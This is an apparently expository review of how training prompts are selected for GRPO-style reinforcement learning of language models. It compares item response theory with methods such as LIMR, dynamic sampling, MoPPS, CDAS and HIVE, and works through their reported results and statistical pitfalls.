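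Two selection methods use the record of a training run in this way, though neither presents itself as item analysis. Li, Zou and Liu (2025), in *LIMR*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 8,523 mathematics problems and recorded each problem's average reward in every epoch, or pass through the data. They then compared each problem's curve with the average curve of all the problems:

score = 1 − (sum over epochs of (problem's reward − average reward)²) / (sum over epochs of (1 − average reward)²)

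The average reward in an epoch resembles a test taker's total score. A test builder would correlate total scores with the results on one item, but LIMR measures the squared distance between a prompt's reward and the average reward, which can rank prompts differently.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, used a simpler statistic, the variance of a prompt's accuracy across epochs. They calculated it from a 500-step run of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on 1,209 problems. An invented example shows how these statistics differ. Suppose that the average pass rate over four epochs is 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, with rewards of 1 or 0:

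| Prompt | Pass rate by epoch | Correlation with average | LIMR score | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steep | 0, 0.1, 0.9, 1 | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.205 |
| Harder than average | 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 | 1 | 0.87 | 0.05 |
| Flat | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | undefined | 0.83 | 0 |
| Always solved | 1, 1, 1, 1 | undefined | 0 | 0 |

LIMR's score is higher for the flat prompt than for the steep one, because it penalizes any departure from the average curve, including a faster rise. Historical variance is higher for the steep prompt. In the one-ability model, when s changes only a little, this variance is approximately (a·p(1 − p))² times the variance of s. The first factor is the square of the Dr. GRPO update, so historical variance is closer to Dr. GRPO's learning signal than to item information.

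The measured variance also includes sampling noise. With eight rollouts per epoch, a prompt whose true pass rate stayed at 0.5 would show a variance of about 0.031 from noise alone. Without noise, the pass rate would have to rise steadily from about 0.2 to 0.8 to produce the same variance. Subtracting an estimate of the noise would better measure how much the prompt's pass rate changed during training.

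Both methods have some experimental support. Li and colleagues trained a fresh copy of the model on the 1,389 problems that scored above 0.6. It averaged 58.1% over three mathematics benchmarks, compared with 57.0% for a model trained on all 8,523 problems and 49.4% for one trained on a random 1,389. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the 16 problems with the highest variance, and it averaged 42.5% over six benchmarks, compared with 40.2% when trained on 16 random problems. Neither comparison isolates discrimination. Selecting by LIMR's score removes problems that the model always or never solves, but so would a filter on pass rates. Comparing the selected problems with others matched for pass rate would show whether the shape of the curve adds anything.

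Checkpoints are also flawed test takers because the model trained on every problem in the record, so a rising curve may reflect a memorized answer as well as growing general ability. Using prompts held out of training would avoid this but would require extra rollouts. Statistics from a whole run may also describe a particular step poorly. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) compared the variance of each prompt's rewards with an estimate of how sharply the training objective curves for that prompt. The two were correlated when both came from the same checkpoint, but not when they came from different ones.

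### More than one ability

A prompt is steep with respect to a particular ability, and a language model probably has many abilities. Multidimensional item response theory gives the test taker a list of abilities and each item a matching list of discriminations. The curve keeps its shape, but the product a·s is replaced by a sum in which each ability is multiplied by the item's discrimination for that ability.

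The link to GRPO also holds in this model. The update becomes a vector, √(p(1 − p)) times the vector of discriminations. Information becomes a matrix with a row and a column for each ability. Guo, Zhuang and colleagues derive this matrix in *From Diagnosis to Generalization* as p(1 − p) times the product of the discrimination vector and its transpose. This equals the GRPO update vector multiplied by its own transpose, so an item's information about any one ability is the square of the update's component for that ability. The comparison with GRPO is again a calculation; Guo and colleagues do not use reinforcement learning.

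A geometry problem that needs a lot of algebra might have a discrimination of 2 for algebra and 0.5 for geometry. At a pass rate of 0.5, its information would be 1 about algebra and 0.0625 about geometry, the same values as the steep and flat coin-flip prompts in the earlier table. A trainer who wants to improve geometry should rank this problem low, whatever its pass rate.

The evidence on how many abilities one needs is mixed. *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation* (2025) gave each language model a single ability and found this explained the models' results well across all its datasets. One ability may be enough to compare finished models that differ greatly in overall strength. Within one training run, though, skills can develop at different speeds. *FADE* (Duncun, Ellison and colleagues, 2026; unrelated to *Don't Let Gains FADE*) tracked 32 abilities during training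 on mathematics. Algebra improved steeply in the first 150 steps, while geometry lagged.

### Training methods that fit an item response model

Researchers used item response theory to choose training data before GRPO existed. *Dynamic Data Selection for Curriculum Learning via Ability Estimation* (2020) estimated the difficulty of training examples together with the model's ability, and selected new data as that ability changed. *A Psychology-based Unified Dynamic Framework for Curriculum Learning* (2024) re-estimated ability in every epoch from a random sample of a thousand examples. It notes that such schemes may at first select so little data for a weak model that the model stops improving.

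*ZPD Detector* (2026) uses the Rasch model, the version of item response theory in which every item has the same discrimination, *a*. It gives stability and robustness as reasons for leaving out *a*. With *a* fixed at 1, information depends only on *p*, so a Rasch model can help the trainer choose prompts only by improving the estimate of *p*.

Guo and colleagues do use discrimination. They first specialized a model in one school subject, then used item information from an item response model with 200 abilities to choose 10% of the questions from six other subjects for further training. With Llama3-8B, accuracy outside the specialized subject was 57.8%, compared with 54.9% after random selection and 55.6% after choosing the questions with the highest estimated difficulty. The training was supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates given answers and can learn even from a question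 it always fails, so the link between item information and the GRPO update does not apply.

Their use of information also has two technical weaknesses. First, they used only seven models as test takers, each specialized in a different subject, which is very few for estimating 200 discriminations per question. Second, they score each question by the determinant of its information matrix. A single question's matrix has rank one, so its determinant is zero whenever there is more than one ability. Taken literally, the formula gives every question the same score, so the ranking must have come from something else.

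Duncun and colleagues applied item response theory to reinforcement learning. Their training set held 150,000 problems and each step used 256 of them, so an average problem would come up only once in almost 600 steps. A running average of that problem's past results would be badly out of date by then. Their method, FADE, instead predicts the log-odds of passing as a weighted sum of the model's 32 current abilities minus the problem's difficulty. The abilities change quickly, while the difficulties change slowly. When the model improves on some algebra problems, its predicted pass rate also rises on algebra problems it has not seen yet.

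On problems held out to test the predictions, FADE's estimates had a rank correlation of 0.82 with actual pass rates, compared with 0.61 to 0.69 for methods that track each problem separately. In eight combinations of model and selection method, using FADE's estimates instead of the selection method's own raised average accuracy by 1.3 to 2.9 percentage points. Replacing the weights with random ones removed most of the improvement in prediction.

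Those weights serve as discriminations, but a text encoder sets them from the wording of the problems before training. FADE ranks problems by the chance of a mixed group, with a bonus for uncertain predictions, rather than by information. Two problems with the same predicted pass rate and uncertainty therefore rank equally, even if one has a steeper curve. FADE's success supports using item response theory to predict p, but it doesn't test whether choosing prompts for high a would help.

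### Measuring is not teaching

Item information measures how much an examiner learns about a test taker, while GRPO's update determines how much the test taker changes. The two are linked in the one-ability model because the ability that the item measures is the only thing training can change. A real prompt can reveal a lot about a model's ability without improving it, and it can also teach the model something that has little to do with that ability.

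Educational measurement has a closer counterpart to trainability, called instructional sensitivity. In its simplest form, it is the pass rate after instruction minus the pass rate before. Suppose 10% of a class pass an item before a lesson and 90% pass it afterwards. The item's instructional sensitivity is 80 percentage points, but if passing is unrelated to general ability on both occasions, the item has no discrimination and gives no information about that ability.

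In the one-ability model, a small rise in s changes the pass rate by a·p(1 − p) times the rise, so instructional sensitivity is proportional to the Dr. GRPO update. This proportionality can fail if training also changes things other than s. LIMR's score and historical variance are both based on a prompt's pass rate over the course of training, so they are more like measures of sensitivity than of discrimination.

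Even so, sensitivity doesn't settle what a prompt teaches. At school the lesson comes from the teacher and the item registers its effect. In reinforcement learning the prompt is the lesson, and the trainer hopes to see the effect on other prompts. A direct test is to train on one prompt and measure everything else, and Wang and colleagues did this with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. Before training, the model solved 36.0% of MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. Training on single problems gave these results:

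| Rank by historical variance, out of 1,209 | MATH500 after training on that problem alone |
|---|---|
| 1 | 74.0% |
| 7 | 64.0% |
| 11 | 64.0% |
| 13 | 74.4% |
| 605 | 71.8% |
| 606 | 64.4% |
| 1,201 | 71.4% |
| 1,209 | 72.2% |

Training on the problem with the lowest variance improved the model almost as much as training on the one with the highest, and clearly more than training on those ranked 7 and 11. Two other low-ranked problems led to much lower scores, 54.0% and 45.0%, but one had a wrong answer key and the other was too hard for the model to solve. Differences of two or three points could be chance, especially since each score comes from the checkpoint that did best on the same benchmark.

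Much of the improvement also came from better formatting rather than better mathematics. The conference abstract of *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* reports that training on a single problem raised the model's score from 36.0% to 73.6%, but only 8.6 points of that gain went beyond correcting the format of the answers. Better formatting alone would thus bring the model to about 65%. By that standard, the problems ranked 7 and 11 produced no mathematical gain, while the one ranked last added about seven points. The model reached 63.4% with no reward for correct answers, when Wang and colleagues trained it only to make its output more varied.

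A problem's subject was no better than its variance at predicting how much training on the problem would help. The problem ranked 11 is about number theory, and training on it brought accuracy on the number theory part of MATH500 to 66.1%. Training on the precalculus problem ranked 605 brought accuracy on the same part to 82.3%.

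## How are contested prompts selected, and does it improve training?

Trainers can't easily predict how much a model will learn from a prompt, so most choose prompts by pass rate. Their methods differ mainly in when they obtain the pass rate. Some generate a full group of rollouts for every prompt and discard the groups they don't want. This measures the current model's pass rate but wastes the discarded rollouts. Others predict the pass rate first and generate rollouts only for the prompts they choose.

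### Filtering after the rollouts

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DAPO*, introduced dynamic sampling as one of several changes to GRPO. Each training step works as follows:

1. Draw a batch of prompts and generate 16 rollouts for each.
2. Score the rollouts and discard every silent group.
3. Put the remaining groups in a buffer.
4. If the buffer holds less than a full batch of 512 groups, draw more prompts and repeat.
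5. Calculate the advantages and update the model.

Yu and colleagues noticed that the share of prompts with 16 correct answers kept rising during training, so without the refill, each batch would have contained fewer and fewer useful groups.

A short calculation shows what the refill changes. Removing the silent groups leaves the sum of the updates over the batch unchanged and only reduces the number that the software divides by. If a share q of all groups is mixed, the average update under dynamic sampling points in the same direction as under plain GRPO and is 1/q times as long. With half the groups silent, dynamic sampling is therefore like plain GRPO with twice the batch size and twice the step length. (This holds for the first update after sampling, without a KL penalty. Common optimizers such as Adam also rescale the update, which cancels much of the extra length but keeps the benefit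 of the larger batch.)

*Reinforce-Ada* (2025) criticizes dynamic sampling for biasing training towards a narrow band of prompts of medium difficulty. By this calculation, plain GRPO has the same bias, since groups whose rollouts all get the same reward have no effect there either. *Reinforce-Ada* adapts the number of rollouts to the prompt, so that hard prompts have more chances to produce a pass.

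*Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (Bae, Hong and colleagues, 2025) tests a band filter, which is stricter. The software generates 16 rollouts for a prompt and keeps the group only if its share of passes lies between two thresholds. It tries the least-visited prompts first and works on many in parallel until 16 groups have qualified. Some of the discarded groups would have produced an update, so a band filter does change the average direction of training.

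Bae and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on mathematics problems with bands of different widths. The middle column below gives average accuracy on five benchmarks. The last column gives the calculated number of rollouts needed to fill a batch if all pass rates from 0 to 1 are equally common.

| Share of passes kept | Average accuracy | Rollouts per batch |
|---|---|---|
| Any (plain GRPO) | 26.3% | 256 |
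| Above 0 and below 1 | 27.3% | 290 |
| 0.1 to 0.9 | 28.4% | 335 |
| 0.2 to 0.8 | 29.8% | 484 |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 30.1% | 622 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 29.9% | 1,451 |

Real datasets have many prompts with pass rates near 0 or 1, so the actual compute required would be higher. The narrowest band takes more than twice as much compute as the next narrowest without improving accuracy.

A 7-billion-parameter model scored 39.6% with plain GRPO, 39.9% with only the silent groups removed, and 41.8% with the band from 0.3 to 0.7. Bae and colleagues also highlight a 12% gain on AMC, a set of competition problems, but that compares the filtered model with the model before reinforcement learning. The filtered model beat plain GRPO on AMC by 4.8 points.

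Small differences in these scores warrant caution. Dropping only the groups without a pass lowered the 3-billion-parameter model's average to 24.9%, and dropping only the groups without a failure lowered it to 24.2%, but dropping both raised it to 27.3%. If groups with all passes or all failures contribute nothing, all three filters should update the model in the same direction on average. Bae and colleagues also rewarded the right format and language, so a group with uniform accuracy could still have produced a small update. Chance is another likely cause, since a single problem on AIME, the hardest of the five benchmarks, changes the AIME score by 3.3 points and the average by about 0.7.

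A trainer can reduce the waste by stopping early. SPEED-RL (Zhang and colleagues) first generates four to eight rollouts per prompt and completes the group only if those results look informative. With groups of 16 and a screen of four, a rejected prompt uses a quarter of the rollouts of a full group. But a screen that requires at least one pass rejects many difficult prompts whose full groups would have been mixed. A prompt with a pass rate of 0.1 fails four times in a row 66% of the time, but fails all 16 times only 19% of the time.

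### Predicting the pass rate first

In *Prompt Curriculum Learning for Efficient LLM Post-Training*, Gao, Kim and colleagues (2025) train a second model, called a value model, to predict the pass rate from the prompt. It learns alongside the main model, so its predictions follow the main model's progress. The method, PCL, then trains the main model on prompts with intermediate predicted pass rates. It found these prompts 12.1 times faster than rollouts did on the MATH dataset and 16.9 times faster on DeepScaleR, though those figures don't include the rest of training. PCL requires the kind of second network that GRPO had removed to save memory.

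Qu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Can Prompt Difficulty Be Online Predicted for Accelerating RL Finetuning*, avoid a second model. Their method, Model Predictive Prompt Selection (MoPPS), stores two numbers for each prompt, which are roughly its counts of past passes and failures. Both start at 1. Together they define a Beta distribution, which describes how plausible each possible pass rate is. At each step the software does the following:

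1. Pick a random set of candidate prompts.
2. For each candidate, draw one pass rate at random from its Beta distribution.
3. Select the prompts whose drawn values are closest to 0.5.
4. Generate rollouts for these prompts and update the model.
5. Update both counts of each selected prompt.

The update makes old results fade:

new count = λ × old count + (1 − λ) × starting count + new results

λ is a number between 0 and 1, and a lower value makes old results fade faster. Suppose λ is 0.5 and a new prompt passes two times out of eight. Its counts become 3 and 7, for an estimated pass rate of 0.30. If it passes six times out of eight on its next visit, the counts become 8 and 6 and the estimate rises to 0.57. Without fading, the estimate would be 0.50.

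The random draw in the second step gives uncertain prompts a chance of selection, but that chance can be small. After eight failures in its first group, a prompt has counts of 1 and 9, and a draw from the resulting distribution exceeds 0.4 only about 1% of the time. MoPPS updates the counts only for prompts it trains on, so a prompt may stay out of training long after the model can solve it. *Small Generalizable Prompt Predictive Models Can Steer Efficient RL Post-Training* (2026) raises this objection and uses one small predictor that shares information across prompts. Duncun and colleagues' FADE, which tracks 32 abilities, has the same advantage.

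Qu and colleagues also prove an upper bound on the error of their estimates, but the bound settles above 0.5 when applied step after step. That is a weaker guarantee than always guessing a pass rate of 0.5, which can never be wrong by more than 0.5. Their measurements are more persuasive. The rank correlation between predicted and actual pass rates was above 0.5 across mathematics, number puzzles and geometry, and it rose during training before levelling off.

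*Dynamics-Predictive Sampling for Active RL Finetuning of Large Reasoning Models* (Mao, Qu and colleagues, 2026) addresses the problem of forgotten prompts differently. It classes each prompt as unsolved, partly solved or fully solved. The software estimates from past results how often a prompt moves between these states, and it updates its forecast of each prompt's state at every step, even for prompts it has not sampled. For example, if an unsolved prompt has a 10% chance per step of becoming partly solved, the forecast chance that it is partly solved after ten steps is 65%, ignoring any further moves. The prompts most likely to be partly solved go into the next batch. The method treats one pass in eight the same as four in eight, so it aims to avoid silent groups but does not favour pass rates near 0.5.

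### A method with an item response curve

The method closest to item response theory is Competence-Difficulty Alignment Sampling (CDAS), from Kong, Guo and colleagues, in *Rethinking the Sampling Criteria in Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*. It gives the model a competence C and each prompt a difficulty D, and it predicts the pass rate with the Rasch curve:

predicted pass rate = 1 / (1 + exp(−(C − D)))

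After each group, the software subtracts the prompt's actual pass rate from its predicted one. The prompt's new D is the average of these differences over all its visits, and C is the negative of the average D across all prompts. Half of each batch comes from prompts just above the model's competence and half from prompts at or just below it.

CDAS takes only the curve from item response theory. A test builder fits a Rasch model by making the differences between predicted and actual results as small as possible. CDAS uses those differences as the difficulty, so they can't vanish. If C is 0 and the model never solves a prompt, D and the predicted pass rate both settle at about 0.40, instead of the predicted pass rate falling to zero.

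The ranking of prompts is still correct, but a match between C and D no longer means a pass rate of 0.5. Solving Kong and colleagues' equations for steady pass rates gives a target pass rate near 0.7 when the model's average is 0.2, and near 0.3 when the average is 0.8. CDAS therefore starts a weak model on fairly easy prompts and moves a strong one to hard prompts. This differs from the rule an adaptive test follows, though it may be a good curriculum.

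### Adding uncertainty

Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Train at the Moving Edge*, found that a prompt's usefulness depends on more than its pass rate. Among prompts of similar difficulty, they measured larger gradients when the model's rollouts had higher entropy, meaning that the model was less sure which word to write next. This fits the formula for the GRPO update, in which the pass rate determines only one of the two factors.

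Their method, HIVE, selects prompts in two stages. It first favours prompts with high entropy in past rollouts and avoids those with several silent groups in a row. It then runs the current model over the text of each remaining prompt and keeps the half whose wording is least predictable to the model. This check takes only 0.82 seconds per step because the model doesn't generate an answer. Wu and colleagues prove that unpredictable prompts lead to unpredictable answers, but the proof assumes that prompt and answer entropy are already almost proportional, up to a constant, so the check must be judged by experiments.

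Some methods sample prompts by learnability, usually defined as the reward variance p(1 − p) or its square root. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) selects each prompt with probability proportional to √(p(1 − p)) + 0.05, where p is estimated from past results. A prompt with an estimate of 0.5 is 11 times as likely to be selected as one with an estimate of 0 or 1, but the added 0.05 ensures that every prompt can still be selected.

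### Fewer updates, less computing or a better model?

A selection method can reduce the number of training updates while using more compute, because generating rollouts that are later discarded takes compute but doesn't count as an update. It can also reach a given accuracy sooner without improving the final accuracy. Many papers report these benefits together, but the evidence for each is different.

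There is strong evidence that selecting contested prompts reduces the number of updates needed. In Bae and colleagues' experiments, training on prompts in the band from 0.4 to 0.6 surpassed the best result of plain GRPO in less than half the updates. But filling the batches took so many rollouts that training took longer overall. Kong and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on the 7,500 training problems of MATH. With CDAS, the model reached 44.5% average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks after 55 steps, slightly more than it reached with random selection after 110.

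Studies differ on how much dynamic sampling slows training. Yu and colleagues found little effect. They reason that when a system waits for the whole batch, a few very long answers take up most of the generation time, so extra prompts add little delay if the hardware has spare capacity. In Kong and colleagues' setup, however, dynamic sampling took 2.33 times as long as CDAS.

Qu and colleagues counted rollouts directly. They trained two models from the DeepSeek-R1-Distill series on MATH and tested them on five mathematics benchmarks:

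| Model size | Selection | Average accuracy | Rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | Random | 48.6% | 737,000 |
| 1.5 billion | Dynamic sampling | 50.5% | 2,933,000 |
| 1.5 billion | MoPPS | 51.7% | 737,000 |
| 7 billion | Random | 59.3% | 287,000 |
| 7 billion | Dynamic sampling | 62.4% | 1,147,000 |
| 7 billion | MoPPS | 62.2% | 287,000 |

MoPPS roughly matched dynamic sampling with a quarter of the rollouts. Its lead of about three points over random selection is harder to interpret because performance collapsed during random-selection training on MATH. Some of the lead may come from avoiding that collapse, which other methods might also prevent.

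HIVE also reduced computing time. Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B took 3.9 million rollouts and 86 hours with HIVE, compared with 13.1 million rollouts and 198 hours with dynamic sampling. HIVE's average accuracy was higher, at 59.7% against 57.8%, but nearly all of that lead came from MATH500, where HIVE scored 93.0% and dynamic sampling 82.9%. On the other five benchmarks the average difference was 0.2 points, so HIVE's clear benefit here is the reduced computation.

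The largest reported gain in final accuracy comes from Yu and colleagues, who trained Qwen2.5-32B and added their changes to GRPO one at a time. Dynamic sampling, added last, raised accuracy on the AIME 2024 competition from 42% to 50%. The comparison did not hold the number of rollouts equal, and dynamic sampling might have contributed less without the other changes. CDAS finished at 45.9%, compared with 44.1% for random selection.

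Independent tests of PCL have had mixed results. *HeaPA* (2026) reports that a version of PCL scored 50.3% after training on DAPO-MATH, level with *Reinforce-Ada* and well above plain GRPO. In Wu and colleagues' main comparison, PCL's average score was 2.2 to 7.3 points below that of dynamic sampling for all five models, though PCL used fewer rollouts. PCL needs an accurate value model, and differences in how the two teams built theirs could explain the mixed results.

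Other experiments found no improvement in accuracy. In *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025), dynamic sampling with groups of eight raised the training objective but not accuracy on the task. The paper suggests that the filter may remove the correct answers to a prompt and leave only the wrong ones. Yu and colleagues' procedure keeps or discards whole groups, so it can't do this, and the result may concern a different implementation. *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard* (2026) tested fixed schedules that move from easy to hard problems in deductive reasoning. The schedules had no consistent advantage over random order, with GRPO or with supervised fine-tuning. Because they don't adapt to the model, this is weaker evidence against methods that track pass rates.

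### Tests with an equal budget

In *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran the most careful comparison. They gave each method the same budget of generated tokens, including those in discarded rollouts, and repeated the training many times with different random seeds. They also preregistered their main tests, writing down the hypotheses and comparisons before running the tests.

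Their filter follows PCL's rule. At each step, it draws 24 candidate problems from MATH and predicts each problem's pass rate from the model's internal state after the model has read it. The model then trains on the six problems with predicted pass rates closest to 0.5 and on two others chosen at random.

At equal tokens, the filter improved accuracy by 1.7 points with Qwen3-0.6B and by 0.8 points with Qwen2.5-1.5B. At equal training time, the gains were 1.0 and 0.5 points. Four other models showed no significant gain on the same pool of problems. Choosing eight of the 24 candidates at random did not help, so the improvement came from which problems the filter chose. Dynamic sampling did worse than plain GRPO, by 1.8 points with Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-1.7B, because the discarded groups used up part of the budget.

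These results also challenge the usual explanation that filtering helps by raising the share of mixed groups. At the standard learning rate, the filter raised that share by 8 to 19 points in every setting, but accuracy improved only in some, and not in those where the share rose most. The candidates' average predicted pass rate was a better indicator of whether accuracy would improve. Accuracy improved significantly in four of the five settings where this average was below 0.5 and in none of the seven where it was above.

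Singh and colleagues' explanation is that choosing the candidates closest to 0.5 makes the training problems easier when most candidates are hard, and harder when most are easy. To test this, they lowered the target from 0.5 to 0.25 and kept the model and problems the same. This reduced accuracy by 2.8 points for Qwen3-0.6B and 1.0 point for Qwen2.5-1.5B, which removed the gain in both models. The rule held in five of six preregistered tests. It failed for Llama-3.2-1B, where the candidates averaged 0.42 but the gain was only 0.4 points and could have been chance.

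Even where the filter helped, it mostly made training faster. With Qwen2.5-1.5B, its lead over plain GRPO peaked at 2.6 points after three sixteenths of the budget and then shrank to 0.8. With the filter, both models reached plain GRPO's final accuracy using 78% of the tokens. When Singh and colleagues doubled the budget for Qwen3-0.6B, the lead fell from 1.9 points to 0.5, too small to distinguish from zero.

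Changing the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, worked almost as well as the filter. On Qwen3-0.6B, doubling it made plain GRPO match the filter. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, starting at double the usual rate and decreasing it to zero brought plain GRPO within half a point of the filter. This is plausible because having fewer silent groups in a batch makes the average update larger or less noisy, and a higher learning rate can provide some of the same benefit without selecting prompts. Papers that report a gain from selection should therefore tune the baseline's learning rate.

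The experiments covered models of up to 4 billion parameters and budgets of 8 to 35 million tokens. Yu and colleagues trained a much larger model, and the share of solved prompts grew throughout the run. Selection may help more in long runs, where an unfiltered batch eventually contains few mixed groups.

### Is one half the right target?

In the one-ability model, item information and the GRPO update both peak at a pass rate of 0.5. In experiments with several models and datasets, Gao and colleagues found that prompts with a pass rate of roughly 0.5 gave the most progress per sample.

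Bae and colleagues offer a theoretical reason for this target. They consider the best model that training could reach under a KL penalty of strength β, and measure how far the current model is from it on a given prompt. Their stated lower limit for this distance is p(1 − p)/(2β²), which peaks at p = 0.5. The limit is a good approximation when β is large, but it isn't valid in general. For β = 1 and p = 0.5 it equals 0.125, while their exact formula for the distance gives 0.120. The exact distance is largest at

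p = β − 1/(exp(1/β) − 1)

This calculation gives a target of 0.42 for β = 1 and 0.10 for β = 0.1. So with a weak penalty, the model has the furthest to go on hard prompts. But the distance doesn't show how quickly training covers it, and each update is small on a prompt with a pass rate of 0.10.

One result from research on learning in people, animals and neural networks suggests training on easier tasks. In *The Eighty Five Percent Rule for Optimal Learning*, Wilson and colleagues (2019) calculated that learners improve fastest when they answer about 85% of the questions correctly. Their learner chooses between two options, such as whether a cloud of dots is moving left or right. When the motion is too weak to see, the learner guesses and is right half the time. Learning makes its perception more precise, which raises accuracy most on motion that is already fairly easy to see.

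In item response theory, this kind of learning makes the curve steeper instead of raising the learner's ability s. A small increase in the slope a changes the pass rate in proportion to (s − b)p(1 − p), which is zero at p = 0.5, where s equals b, and largest at a pass rate of about 0.82. Wilson and colleagues' curve, based on the normal distribution, gives 0.84. The 85% rule and the 50% rule are therefore compatible, because they describe different kinds of learning. A mathematics problem with an open answer also differs from the two-choice task, because a pass rate of 0.5 on it can't come from guessing.

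Guessing matters for multiple-choice prompts, even if training changes only s. Item information and the GRPO update both peak at a pass rate of about 0.81 for prompts with two options (guessing parameter c = 0.5) and about 0.68 for prompts with four (c = 0.25). These figures are calculated from the standard three-parameter curve. A trainer who selects yes-or-no questions with a pass rate of 0.5 would be choosing the ones on which the model is only guessing.

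The token budget also affects the best target. *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard* found that answers grow longer as problems get harder, so a hard prompt uses more tokens per rollout. If two prompts would produce equally large updates, the easier one is the better use of a fixed number of tokens. This would move the best target somewhat above 0.5 and may partly explain why Singh and colleagues' target of 0.25 did badly.

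Other work favours harder prompts. ReNCE, another training method, prioritises prompts that the model fails at least half the time. *Hard Examples Are All You Need* (2025) found that GRPO brought the largest gains when models trained on the hardest prompts. This finding and Singh and colleagues' results address different choices, although they seem to conflict. The 2025 paper selects a fixed set of training prompts using the starting model's pass rates, whereas Singh and colleagues' filter selects prompts again at every step.

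A trainer who picks a fixed set of prompts needs to know how much each prompt can contribute over the whole run. GRPO's objective for a prompt, 2 arcsin(√p), can still rise by 2.50 if the pass rate p starts at 0.1, by 1.57 if it starts at 0.5 and by 0.64 if it starts at 0.9. The prompt that starts at 0.1 can therefore contribute almost four times as much as the one that starts at 0.9, if the model begins to solve it and the run is long enough. A trainer who can choose again at every step can wait to use a hard prompt until its pass rate has risen towards 0.5.

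## When does a contested prompt teach nothing useful?

GRPO's update depends on which rollouts earned the reward, regardless of why. If four of eight answers pass because the model partly understands the problem, the update may strengthen that understanding. The advantages are exactly the same if four pass because the model guessed or the grader made mistakes, so a filter on pass rates can't separate these cases. It also can't detect prompts that look contested only because the trainer sampled too few rollouts, prompts whose instructions allow two readings, or prompts where some rollouts earned the reward without doing the task.

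### Too few rollouts

*Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* tests how consistent difficulty labels are when the same model answers the same prompts again. It uses Qwen2.5-0.5B and 1,023 mathematics problems, and labels a prompt hard if at most 10% of its rollouts pass. Agreement between two rounds is the number of prompts labelled hard in both, divided by the number labelled hard in at least one.

| Rollouts per prompt | Predicted agreement |
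|---|---|
| 8 | 0.63 |
| 16 | 0.73 |
| 40 | 0.81 |
| 64 | 0.84 |
| 128 | 0.88 |
| 242 | 0.90 |
| 2,111 | 0.95 |

The predictions come from a statistical model fitted to 128 rollouts per prompt, so the last two rows extrapolate beyond the data. To test the model, the researchers fixed its predictions for 40 and 64 rollouts before measuring. The measured values were 0.85 and 0.87, slightly better than predicted.

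An agreement of 0.63 means that about 23% of the prompts labelled hard in one round are not labelled hard in the next, if both rounds label equally many. A prompt is labelled hard only if it fails all eight rollouts. A prompt with a true pass rate of 0.2 fails all eight 17% of the time, while one with a true pass rate of 0.05 passes at least once 34% of the time. Most of the disagreement comes from prompts near the cutoff, so a dataset with fewer of them would need fewer rollouts.

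Repeating the training doesn't necessarily help. An earlier study of "unlearnable" prompts combined labels from five training runs and excluded any prompt that went unrewarded in at least one of them. This rule kept 74 of 292 hard candidates, while excluding only the prompts that went unrewarded in all five runs would have kept 228. Of the 218 excluded prompts, 116 passed at least once when the researchers later sampled 128 rollouts for each. Pooling rollouts also works better than combining verdicts. One estimate from 128 rollouts gave an agreement of 0.88, but requiring four separate batches of 32 to agree that a prompt was hard gave only 0.79.

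Trainers often sort prompts on much less evidence. *sGPO* (2026) uses eight rollouts per prompt to decide what to train on. It removes prompts with a measured pass rate above 0.75 and sets aside those with no passing rollouts, mixing only a sample of them back in. By the binomial formula, a prompt with a true pass rate of 0.6 has an 11% chance of being removed as too easy, and one with a true pass rate of 0.1 has a 43% chance of being counted as unsolved.

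### Capitalization on chance

Test builders face a related problem called capitalization on chance. When they pick the items with the best statistics from a trial, those results are partly due to luck, so the statistics get worse on the next sample of students.

The same thing happens to a trainer who looks for pass rates of 0.5. Suppose 900 of 1,000 prompts have a true pass rate of 0.8 and the other 100 have a true pass rate of 0.5. The trainer samples eight rollouts for each prompt and keeps the prompts with exactly four passes. On average, this selects 41 of the easier prompts and 27 of the harder ones. Every selected prompt has a measured pass rate of 0.5, but their true pass rates average 0.68. The share of mistakes among the selected prompts grows as the desired prompts become rarer.

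Dynamic sampling measures the current model afresh, but it has a similar problem because it selects groups by the same rewards it then uses for the update. A prompt with a pass rate of 0.05 gives a mixed group of eight only when at least one rollout passes. The average reward in its mixed groups is therefore 0.15, three times the true rate. Before division by the standard deviation, a pass in such a group gets an advantage of about 0.85 instead of 0.95. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty grading, notes that group-relative advantages are too small on hard prompts and too large on easy ones.

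One remedy is to record how many attempts each estimate is based on. Duncun, Ellison and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Mixed Groups*, point out that a recorded pass rate of 0 does not show whether the prompt failed once or twenty times. Their method, RIDGE, keeps counts of passes and failures as MoPPS does, but starts both at one half. The estimate is then 0.25 after one failure, 0.056 after eight and 0.029 after sixteen. Replacing this estimate with the latest raw pass rate lowered average mathematics accuracy by 1.2 points. The starting counts also matter when there have been few attempts. MoPPS starts both at 1, which would give an estimate of 0.10 after eight failures.

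Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient RLVR Training via Weighted Mutual Information Data Selection*, go further and treat the uncertainty as a reason to choose a prompt. If *m* is the estimated pass rate and *n* is the sum of the two counts, one more rollout reduces the variance of the estimate by an expected

*m*(1 − *m*) / (*n* + 1)²

The top of the fraction depends on difficulty and the bottom on the amount of evidence. A new prompt with both counts at 1 has *m* = 0.5 and *n* = 2, so the expected reduction is 0.028. After four passes and four failures, *m* is still 0.5, but *n* is 10 and the expected reduction is only 0.002. Zhou and colleagues argue that methods based on difficulty alone keep choosing prompts whose pass rates are already known. Their method, INSIGHT, multiplies a difficulty score by the information a group of rollouts would give about the pass rate.

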